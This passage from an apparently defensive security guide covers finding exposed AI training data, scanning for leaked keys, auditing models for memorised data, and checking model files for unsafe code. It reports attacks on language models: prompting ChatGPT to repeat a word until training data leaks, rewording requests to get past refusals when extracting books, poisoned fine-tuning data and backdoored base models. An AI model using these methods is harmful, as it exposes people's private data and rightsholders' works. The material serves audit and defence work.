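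A random check helps because it does not rely on either scan. The team could pick ten departments at random and ask each to show every AI system it uses. Suppose they show 40 systems and the inventory lacks 12 of them. That is 30% missing, compared with the 17% estimated from the two scans, which suggests that both scans miss some of the same systems. The team can then check what the 12 systems have in common. If most of them run in accounts that nobody connected to the cloud scan, connecting those accounts will help more than scanning the code again.

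## Finding training data left exposed in storage and public datasets

The appliance company's inventory lists one bucket of tickets, but there are copies elsewhere. Engineers set some tickets aside to test the finished model, saved a cleaned-up version of the rest and copied a few thousand to a shared folder to see what customers write about. The security team has to find these copies and check who can read them and what they contain. The best-documented exposures had simple causes, such as a sharing link that gave access to too many files or a database that didn't require a login.

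### Working back from the training job

The configuration of each training, fine-tuning or evaluation job lists the locations it reads from and writes to. The cloud provider's access log, if enabled, shows which locations the job's service identity actually used. The two lists differ when, for example, a script contains a hard-coded storage address. The team looks up what writes to each location, then what writes to that source, and so on until it reaches a system that people use directly, in this case the helpdesk.

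Evaluation data is easy to overlook because the model isn't trained on it, but the appliance company's test set consists of real tickets with the clerks' replies. Search databases also need checking, since teams may load text into them to sort and label it.

Two such databases caused the exposure at Veritone, a US company whose AI redacts documents and analyses police video. UpGuard's *Veritone AI* (2024) describes how the security firm's analysts found both servers, which ran the search software Elasticsearch and were open to anyone on the internet without a login. Together they held about 550 gigabytes in more than 1.6 billion documents, including training data, system logs, plain-text passwords and the details of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security. The servers ran in Microsoft's cloud for government customers, and Veritone had advertised that it passed the stringent security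 audit required to work there.

Elasticsearch did not require a login by default, UpGuard's Greg Pollock told Axios for *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets*. Scheduled attempts to connect to each database from outside the company without credentials would have revealed the missing login requirement. UpGuard also recommends checking the Elasticsearch settings automatically and accepting connections only from approved addresses. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Open Elasticsearch server exposes 676 million US identity records* reported another open server of this kind.

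### Who can actually read it

A bucket's own settings show only some of the access people have to it. Effective access is what each person or program can do once all the rules combine, including permissions inherited from a wider project and any links or keys in circulation. The ticket bucket's policy may list one writer and one reader, as the company intended, while an old "data analyst" role lets 60 people read every bucket in the account. To find that role, the team has to check the permissions each identity holds as well as the bucket's settings.

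Inherited permissions are common in AI work because hosted tools often come with a service identity. Tenable, which sells cloud scanners, found that 77% of organisations had set up Google's AI notebooks with a default service identity that has excessive permissions. Anyone who can run code in such a notebook may be able to read whatever that identity can.

Sharing links are harder to trace. Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to download them from an Azure storage account. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a secret built into the web address. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token opened the whole account instead of just the models. The account also held 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords,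 private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also allowed writing and deleting, so a stranger could have replaced the models that visitors downloaded. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the incident exposed no customer data.

A researcher first published the token in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later.

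The account appeared private in its settings throughout those three years. The user's browser creates this type of token and signs it with the account's key, so Azure keeps no record of it. The team therefore has to search code, documents and public repositories for these tokens. That search is fairly easy because the address includes the token's permissions and expiry date. The security company Trend Micro suggests flagging any unexpired token that allows writing. Storage logs also help identify tokens in use, but the customer has to turn on and pay for the logs, and they don't show unused tokens.

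Microsoft's scanner had already flagged this link in one of the company's repositories, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. Having a second person review dismissed findings would have taken much less work than the investigation that followed.

For outside sharing, Wiz recommends a separate storage account that holds nothing private, so that a token that grants too much access exposes only files meant for release. It also recommends using either tokens tied to an employee's identity, which last at most seven days, or tokens tied to a stored policy that an administrator can cancel. The type of token in Microsoft's link has no such control, so to cancel one, the owner must replace the account's key, which also breaks every other token signed with it.

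### Classifying a sample of the contents

Nobody can read two million tickets, so a person usually checks a random sample and software searches the rest. A sample works well for finding common kinds of data. If a third of the tickets contain a home address, reading a few dozen will make that obvious.

It works badly for rare ones. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 contains a card number, or 200 in the whole bucket. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 tickets includes at least one of them is

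1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or slightly under 10%. If the sample contains no card numbers, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 tickets in 1,000 have one, which still allows for 6,000 in the bucket. The team should therefore search every ticket for card numbers. Each contains a check digit calculated from the others, so software can discard about nine in ten random strings of digits. Photographs that customers attached need separate treatment, because a text search will not find a card number in a picture.

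File names are a poor substitute for inspecting the files' contents. Paganini (2026) reports in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* that Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, surveyed 535,480 storage buckets that let anyone list their files, across five cloud platforms. The company collected the lists in March 2026 and counted 19.6 billion files, including 985,645 database exports, 685,047 files of types that normally hold passwords or keys, and another 250,563 with "salary" in their names.

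Mysterium did not read the contents of the files. A settings file may be a template with the passwords left blank, a file with "secret" in its name may be a novel, and some owners make their buckets public on purpose. Permission to list files is also separate from permission to open them. Mysterium claims only that strangers can "frequently" download the files they see listed, although Paganini describes all 19.6 billion as accessible to anyone with a browser. The survey also leaves out buckets where the file list is private but anyone who knows a file's address can open it. It is good evidence that open storage is common, but it does not count leaked passwords or separate training data from other files. The appliance company could use a similar search of file names to decide which files to open first.

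### How secret scanning works

Passwords and keys need their own search because a single one can give access to other systems. A scanner begins by matching patterns. Many services issue keys that are easy to recognise because they have a fixed prefix and length. For others, a rule looks for a string in the right format near a word such as the service's name. Loose rules also match strings that aren't keys. In a GitHub code review, a reviewer added extra characters to an old Atlassian key, found that a proposed rule still matched it, and suggested requiring an exact length.

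The scanner then filters out matches that are unlikely to be real, such as placeholders and strings with too little randomness, along with repeats of the same key. Finally, it sends each remaining candidate to the service that would have issued it, usually with a harmless request such as asking which account the key belongs to. The key is live if the service accepts it. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner from Truffle Security, recognises more than 800 types of secret and can try to log in with each secret it classifies.

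This last check removes most false alarms, but it also misses real secrets. A database password may work only from inside the company's network, and a private key may be found with nothing to show which machine it unlocks. When the appliance company scans its own tickets, it should treat an unconfirmed match as real until somebody has traced it.

A live key can also be harmless. Google's keys for maps are meant to appear in web pages, but they begin with the same characters as keys for its Gemini models, which someone else could use to run up charges. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) explains that GitHub's default protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, lets both kinds through because they match the same pattern. The firm scanned The Stack v3, a collection of public code from 224 million repositories assembled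 for training language models, and 51.8% of the live credentials it found were of types that this protection does not block.

### Live keys in public datasets

The appliance company may also train on data that strangers published, or publish some of its own. In 2026, Truffle Security reported scanning every public dataset on Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open training data. Dylan Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes how Truffle Security copied about 815,000 dataset repositories, including every branch and large file, and converted archives and binary files to text that its TruffleHog scanner could read. The scan covered 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets.

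| Credentials for | Live | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | 11,496 | Paid use of models at the owner's expense |
| Databases | 8,594 | Mostly small test databases, but one held 617.7 GB |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Slack and Mailgun | 5,885 | Company chat and email sending |
| Amazon Web Services | 3,343 | 907 could list storage buckets |
| Hugging Face | 787 | 237 could change models or datasets |
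| GitHub | 349 | 223 could change code |
| Docker Hub | 318 | Publishing of container images |

These groups make up about 39,000 of the 221,303 credentials, less than a fifth. Ayrey chose them partly to show how much damage a leaked key can do, and they are not typical of the full set. Even among the databases, the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But some of the Amazon keys gave access to buckets holding 51.7 terabytes. The owners had configured these buckets to block public access, so a check for public buckets would not have flagged them.

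Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a live key, but those that did include some of the most widely reused. The Stack (an earlier collection of public code) and its copies held 51,571 different live keys, and the Dolma collections from the research institute AllenAI held 28,110. The true total is probably higher, because the scans of about 145,000 repositories did not finish cleanly.

Two of Ayrey's larger claims are less well supported than the counts. He estimates that the stolen AI use is worth "at least" $920,000 a year by multiplying 768 OpenAI and Anthropic keys by a default spending limit of $100 a month. That limit only caps spending, and a live key may belong to an account that nobody funds. He also reports that one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. He does not explain how the firm made that estimate, and he writes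 that the firm read no stored data.

Truffle Security, which sells secret scanning, has found more secrets as its scans have grown. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the firm scanned 400 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 11,908 live secrets. Despite the title, the firm scanned one month's archive, not DeepSeek's own training data, which the Chinese AI company has not published.

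| | Common Crawl, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scanned | 400 terabytes, compressed | 7.6 petabytes |
| Live secrets | 11,908 | 221,303 |
| Live secrets per terabyte | About 30 | About 29 |
| Secrets that appeared more than once | 63%, across web pages | 44%, across datasets |

The later scan covered 19 times as much data and found almost 19 times as many secrets, so it does not suggest that leaks became more common. The near-identical rate does not prove that they stayed level either, because the firm measured the web archive in compressed form and the two collections contain different material. The repeat rates also measure different things, because the 2025 study counts a key as repeated if a web developer pasted it into every page of one site, while the 2026 figure counts keys that spread from one dataset to another.

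### Testing keys that belong to someone else

Truffle Security produced these counts by logging in with other people's credentials. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access, and the owner of a leaked key has not authorised a stranger to try it. A court's view of a single harmless request would depend on the country and the details, so a company should get legal advice before testing someone else's key.

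The service may also have its own rules. Trend Micro's researchers used an exposed Azure token to confirm that they could change the files Microsoft used to distribute one of its Windows programs. Microsoft advised future researchers that using a token to access other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Researchers may report a suspicious token without testing it, and Microsoft will investigate.

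Besides checking whether the keys could log in, Ayrey's team looked up the sizes of databases and buckets, but it did not list or open the files inside. Testing the keys was useful because a provider is more likely to act on a list of working keys than on millions of strings that might be keys. But the owners had not agreed to these checks, and even the size of a private database reveals something about its owner's business.

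A company checking its own data has less reason to take that risk. The appliance company can test the keys it issued, turn off the live check for any keys that customers pasted into tickets, and report those to the customer or the issuing service instead. Leon's team could not realistically contact some 12,000 website owners, so it also relied on the issuers and got several thousand keys revoked or replaced that way.

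### Tracing the copies

People who work on models constantly make copies of data. A notebook saves the results of each step, so a file that appears to hold only code may also contain customers' names. Software that downloads a dataset often leaves a cache on the machine. Ayrey found 63 Hugging Face tokens that their owners had published in their own datasets, typically through a notebook, a cache file or a backup uploaded by accident. A dataset's author should scan the complete upload, including hidden folders. When Hugging Face first announced TruffleHog scanning for its site, the tool skipped files in large-file storage, where big datasets usually sit, so an old clean result may not cover them.

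Copies of training data are also common in experiment trackers, which record each training run's settings and results, and sometimes samples of the data. In 2025, Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of machine learning tools open to anyone on the internet, including some that belonged to large technology companies. Some exposed training datasets and raw data along with the models, according to 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone*. The article attributes the problem to neglect of basic account security and authentication. A team could find this fault in minutes by opening the address of every tracker in its inventory from a home connection without signing in.

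Contractors who label or write training data also hold copies, as the theft from the training-data company Mercor showed. The appliance company should ask its contractors where they store the tickets, who can access them and when they delete them. It should also list each contractor's copy in the inventory.

Data that has been public may remain accessible after the original is made private. Kowatek's *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets* reports that the security company Lasso found 20,580 GitHub repositories that Microsoft's Copilot could still draw on after their owners had made them private, because Bing had cached them. Data can also spread from one public dataset to another. Somebody pasted a key for the blockchain service Infura into a ChatGPT conversation, which a research collection captured. Other people built on that collection, and the key ended up in 1,131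 datasets.

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless, but leaked personal data can't be revoked. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found personal information that nobody had filtered out of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text, gathered from the web for training models. According to pera's summary, *AI Training Data Set Exposes Millions of Personal Records*, the researchers confirmed thousands of identity documents, including passports and birth certificates, and over 800 job applications that they matched to real people.

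Suppose a job applicant finds her CV in the collection and deletes it from her website. Anyone who has already downloaded the image still has it, and so does everyone who received a smaller collection made from that download. The maintainers can remove her entry from the next version, but not from earlier copies or from models that other people have trained. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues that privacy laws in the US and elsewhere may apply to those later users as well as to the original developers. If so, the applicant could complain to more organisations, but she has no practical way to identify them.

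### What to do with exposed data

The appliance company should close public access as soon as it confirms the exposure, and save the access logs before they expire. It should then try the exposed address from outside, without a login, to check that the change worked. Veritone took six days to secure its servers after UpGuard's first message. It took two days to reply, and then referred UpGuard to an outside bug bounty programme. Publishing a contact address that reaches someone authorised to switch off a database would shorten that delay.

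Closing the bucket does nothing about keys that strangers have already copied, so the company must revoke every secret in the data, even those it cannot prove anyone took. Many owners never do this. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 leaked pairs of Amazon keys that still worked. The live credentials in The Stack v3 had been public for a median of 784 days. GitHub reports many leaked keys to the services that issued them, but it does not require those services to revoke them. After Ayrey's team reported a key that belonged to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Ayrey found that somebody had revoked it within a day, but other credentials from the same leak still worked. The company should therefore test each key again after revoking it.

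The company should then delete the tickets from the bucket, along with any copies in notebooks, in caches or with contractors. It may need to keep one locked copy until it has worked out whose data was in it. If it had published the tickets as a dataset, it should withdraw every version and ask known users to delete their copies, since publishing a corrected version would leave the old one available.

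Whether to notify people depends on what the data contained and who may have read it. Under the EU's data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Good logs may show that only the company's own programs opened the files. Without such logs, the company cannot rule out that somebody downloaded everything.

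Retraining is the most expensive option, and the company can often avoid it. A revoked key is useless even if the model outputs it, so revoked keys alone don't justify retraining. If the model was trained on names, addresses or complaints, the decision depends on whether tests show that it reproduces them and on who can query it.

If outsiders could also write to the bucket, they may have changed what the model learned, a danger Pollock raised about Veritone. The team can compare the export used for each training run with an earlier copy that outsiders could not have altered. If the two match, nobody tampered with the examples in between. If they differ and nobody can explain why, or if no trustworthy copy exists, the company should take the model offline, rebuild the dataset from the helpdesk's records and train again.

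## Testing whether a model gives away its training data

Even if the appliance company secures every copy of its support tickets, some of them could still leak through the assistant. A model can reproduce text it was trained on, so anyone allowed to send it questions, including any visitor if it is on a public website, may be able to recover some of that text.

A model has memorised a piece of its training data if it gives that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. A model may have memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

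Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, so they learn only that the model was trained on it. This reveals little if the record is a complaint about a kettle, but if the model was trained on a clinic's letters, it could reveal that someone was a patient.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that training data can be extracted from a live product. ChatGPT was prompted to repeat one word until its output broke down, and a small fraction of what followed was text copied from its training data. The attack produced training data 150 times as often as normal use did, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The training that turned the model into a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

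### Planting markers before training

An audit by the model's owner starts before training, when engineers add invented records, called canaries, to the training data. Each canary contains a random secret. Because the engineers chose the secrets, they know what to look for afterwards. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and a measure called exposure.

The appliance company might use the sentence "The locker code for Ada Quill is" followed by four random digits. It would plant some canaries once and others 4 or 16 times, then train a test model with the same settings it uses for the real one. A program then calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the 10,000 possible codes, ranks the codes from most to least likely and finds the planted one's position.

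exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(1), or about 13.3, the maximum for four digits. At rank 100 the exposure is about 6.6, and at rank 5,000 it is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. In one of Carlini's experiments, a small model was trained on financial news that contained a nine-digit number. The model ranked that number first among a billion candidates, an exposure of about 30.

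Some canaries will have high exposure by chance. A code the model has not memorised is equally likely to appear at any rank in the list, so it has a 1 in 64 chance of an exposure of 6 or more. With 64 canaries, at least one will probably reach that score even if the model memorised none. The team should compare the canaries' median exposure with the median for codes it never planted.

Carlini's team also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times among billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the team to extract it. To check that the measure works on real secrets, the team trained small models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron. They extracted three of the ten card and social security numbers they tested.

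A canary's design can determine the test result. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned an OpenAI model on about 10,000 bank customers' queries, including 64 canaries whose replies each contained a four-digit reference. When the query also contained the reference, the model learned to copy it, so median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. Blanking out the reference in the query forced the model to memorise it, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

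In some support tickets, the clerk repeats an order number that the customer typed, and in others the clerk looks up the customer's address and adds it to the reply. If the company plants only numbers that customers typed, the audit could find no leaks even though the model memorises addresses.

Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.7 to 13.3. With a rate that shrank over time, the same move lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3. Canaries also affect each other's scores. Those that appeared four times scored 3.4 when all canaries appeared equally often, but 13.3 in a mixture that included more frequent ones. A low score from a single test design is therefore weak evidence of safety.

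The team also has to choose how closely canaries should resemble real tickets. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that strange canaries help estimate the worst case, while realistic ones are better for reassuring people whose data looks similar. The company can plant both kinds.

### Prompting with real tickets

Canaries measure how readily the training method makes a model memorise data, but the company also needs to know whether the model has memorised its actual customers' records. The usual test takes 100 tokens (word fragments, not access keys) from a training record. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50.

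The team should count near matches as well as exact ones, since an address with one letter wrong still identifies a house. In Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), near matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones.

A model can correctly complete a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper's team tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. When it had to produce only 10 tokens, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed 1.84% of the later passages, which count as false positives, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the later ones. Support replies contain many stock phrases, so short matches could be even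 more misleading there.

The company can compare against tickets that it set aside at random before training and checked for duplicates. Newer tickets are less suitable because products and wording change. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones. A program that only counted words, and never used the model, could identify 94.7% of the old articles with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

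Cooper and colleagues use the comparison to set a threshold. The team scores each training ticket by the probability the model gives to its true continuation, then does the same for, say, 999 tickets it kept out of training. If it flags only training tickets that score above the tenth-highest of those 999, the same threshold would wrongly flag, on average, at most 1% of tickets the model never saw. At that rate, 100,000 unseen tickets could produce up to 1,000 false alarms on average, so a large audit needs a stricter threshold and more tickets for comparison.

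The team should also run the prompts on the base model it downloaded. If both models reproduce a passage, it may have come from the base model's earlier training data instead of the tickets.

### Why one attempt understates the risk

Many tests check only the output produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. Real applications usually add some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this kind of test missed the training text because one token was wrong. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing that text on each attempt.

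If a record appears in a share p of samples, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 90% chance of seeing the record at least once, that has to fall to 0.1:

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

For a record that appears in 1% of samples (p = 0.01), n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229.1, so 230 samples are enough for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. An owner with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate p without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the record's tokens.

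The calculation needs the probability for one record, not an average over many. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an open model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens of its source in 2.15% of outputs. If every prompt had carried that risk, ten attempts per prompt would have produced at least one success for about 20% of prompts. The actual figure was 3.1%, because the model reproduced a few texts most of the time and the rest almost never. The average can therefore be low even when a few customers' records are very likely to leak.

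*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that failed attempts to extract training data do not prove that a model memorised none of it. The audit report should give the number of attempts and the method, so that readers can judge what the audit might have missed.

### How well membership tests work

Researchers usually evaluate membership tests by AUC, the chance that a random training record gets a higher score than a random one that wasn't in the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

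Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. For each record, they compared models trained on it with models that were not. Even this computationally intensive attack scored below 0.7 under typical conditions, in which a model is trained on each record once. Repeated training on the same records made the attack easier. On one small model, it scored 0.620 after a single pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Wang and colleagues tested six methods that need less computation on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found none significantly better than chance.

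Those results concern pre-training. Fine-tuning often uses a small dataset several times, and an attacker may be able to download the base model for comparison. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested an attack on two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The attack scored 0.90 and 0.94 with access to the base model, but only 0.61 and 0.64 without it. The appliance company's base model is public, so the company should assume that attackers have a copy. However, the attack requires token probabilities, which the company's website does not need to return.

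A test with good average scores can still be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose a test catches half of all training records with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data. It would flag 50 of them along with 495 others, so its precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data, would be only about 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar problem with the method that Hayes's team used, whose precision fell substantially for well-trained models when training records were realistically rare among the candidates.

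A membership test also cannot replace an extraction test. Of the 1,000 records that the 2025 study ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. But even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Books from production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening passage and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused at first, so the researchers searched automatically for wordings that got past the refusals. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

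| Model | Share of book recovered | Refused the opening request | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to continue, so it may have memorised more. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

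The choice of books limits how far these results apply to support tickets. The experiment mostly used books that another model was known to have memorised, and most attempts still recovered 10% or less. A famous novel may appear many times in training data, while most tickets appear once. The experiment is stronger evidence about safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse the opening request. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text stopped some early runs, but changing a setting and rewording the request reduced the blocking.

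Fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text and reported recovering up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on synthetic text recovered far less. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text from its earlier training, but distinguishes this from leaking the fine-tuning data.

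### Recovering fine-tuning data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the appliance company's situation. The researchers fine-tuned four models on about 5,000 questions and answers, then tried to recover the questions using only the text the models returned. They asked for questions on about 400 mathematics and coding topics, using about 40,000 outputs. They recovered 2.38% of the fine-tuning questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

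In a further test, 50 poisoned examples added before training taught the model to answer a request about a topic with a question about that topic. The recovery rate rose to 8.84%. The best filter tested missed most of the poisoned examples.

Anyone who writes to the company's helpdesk can contribute to its training data in the same way. However, the main experiment trained models to predict the questions as well as the answers. If the company trains its model to predict only the clerks' replies, the model is less likely to memorise customers' messages, although those replies may repeat names and addresses.

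Two other attacks depend on conditions that the company can check. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes an attack on services that return token scores along with the text, so the company should switch those scores off for outside users. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the maker of a base model can hide a backdoor that later reveals a customer's fine-tuning data. Under ideal conditions, this attack recovered nearly all the training queries, and simple detection did not fully stop it.

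### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Protects | Leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Text that appears many times | Unique records | Processing the data before training |
| Removing records | Whatever the search finds | Unusual formats and typing errors | Checking the data, and retraining if the model already exists |
| Differential privacy | Each single record, up to a set limit | People with many records | Slower training and a less accurate model |
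| Output filter | Recognisable copies in answers | Near copies and stolen weights | Checking every answer |
| Access-controlled retrieval store | Data kept out of training | Anything its permissions wrongly allow | Maintaining permissions for each user |

Deduplicating the training data usually gives the most protection for the effort. The Comma model reproduced 0.9% of passages that appeared once in its training data and 48.5% of those that appeared at least ten times, although the second figure comes from only 26 prompts. Helpdesk tickets can repeat a customer's address every time somebody replies and quotes the earlier emails, so the company should remove those quotations as well as identical tickets.

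Removing names, addresses and card numbers from training data helps even with text that appears only once. Carlini and colleagues recommend doing this whenever possible but warn that no list of patterns will catch every secret. An audit with canaries can show how much the missed secrets matter.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. The training method M must satisfy

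Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the result can depend on that record. The training program limits this dependence by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. If one customer has 40 tickets, a guarantee for each ticket protects her much less than it protects any single ticket, so the company should group her tickets and protect them as one record.

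In Carlini's tests, training with differential privacy reduced a canary's exposure from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2. The model's prediction error rose by 8% to 44%, depending on the noise, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. Those tests used small models and early software. Google has since trained a much larger model, described in *VaultGemma* (2025), with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorisation, but the model was still less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

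Output filters are easier to add to an existing system, but one that looks only for exact copies will miss the near matches that were common in Gemma. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) makes this objection. Ahmed's team also got past some filters by asking for shorter passages. Limiting requests per user slows repeated sampling, though an attacker can open several accounts.

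A retrieval store suits facts that only some people should see, because the application can check who is asking before it fetches them. Records can also be deleted from the store without retraining the model. The appliance company could fine-tune its model on cleaned replies to teach it the right tone, and fetch order details only for the customer they belong to. It would need differential privacy only if it had a good reason to train on the sensitive text.

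### What posture tools check

AI-SPM tools usually check the data going into a model and access to the model, not what the model has memorised. A tool may report that a training job reads card numbers and that the resulting model has a public endpoint. Those findings help decide which models to audit first. But a tool with read-only access to cloud settings cannot plant canaries, and its checks do not include prompting the model with thousands of tickets.

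A vendor may sell adversarial testing alongside its posture tool, so a buyer should ask what its "data leakage" test does. A test that searches for card numbers in answers can run without the training data, but it can't distinguish a memorised number from an invented one. A test for memorisation has to compare the output with the company's own records and with similar records that the model wasn't trained on.

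The company can add the date and result of the latest audit to the model's inventory record. A posture tool that supports custom rules can then flag any live model that was trained on sensitive data and has not been audited since its last training run.

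## Checking model files, weights and software packages

Other people wrote most of the software that the appliance company's assistant runs on. The company's engineers downloaded the base model from a public repository, and they load it with open-source packages that strangers maintain. The model file and the packages can both contain code that steals keys from the machine that loads them. The company also has to protect its fine-tuned weights, which may contain memorised tickets.

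### How loading a model can run code

A saved model is mostly numbers, but the program that loads it also needs information about how to arrange them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions that Python carries out when it opens the file. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs operating system commands. They are meant to rebuild the model, but an attacker can add an instruction that copies the machine's passwords, and the model may still load and answer questions normally.

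Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only numbers and the labels describing them, so the file contains no code to run. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Those that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month in total.

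These figures count files that could carry harmful code, though very few do. But researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider control of the machine. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

### Checks before the first load

Engineers should first check who published the model. Anyone can upload a copy of a well-known model to a model hub under a similar account name, so engineers should follow the link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub.

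When the engineers choose a repository for its safetensors file, they should download only the files they need, because many publishers keep an old pickle copy beside it. Kellas's team also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, that came with a pickle file of training settings. Some repositories also include Python code that defines the model's structure. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option to trust it, and the engineers should leave that option off unless someone has read the code.

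If a model exists only as a pickle, users can try to load it with the restricted loader in PyTorch, the most common library for building models. This loader permits only a short list of functions. It is now the default, but it rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas's team examined. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will load, and users may not notice.

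A scan can catch known attack methods. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, including their own, PickleBall. PickleBall identifies which functions a model's library needs and blocks the rest.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Safe models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
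| ModelTracer | Watches for suspicious actions during loading | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
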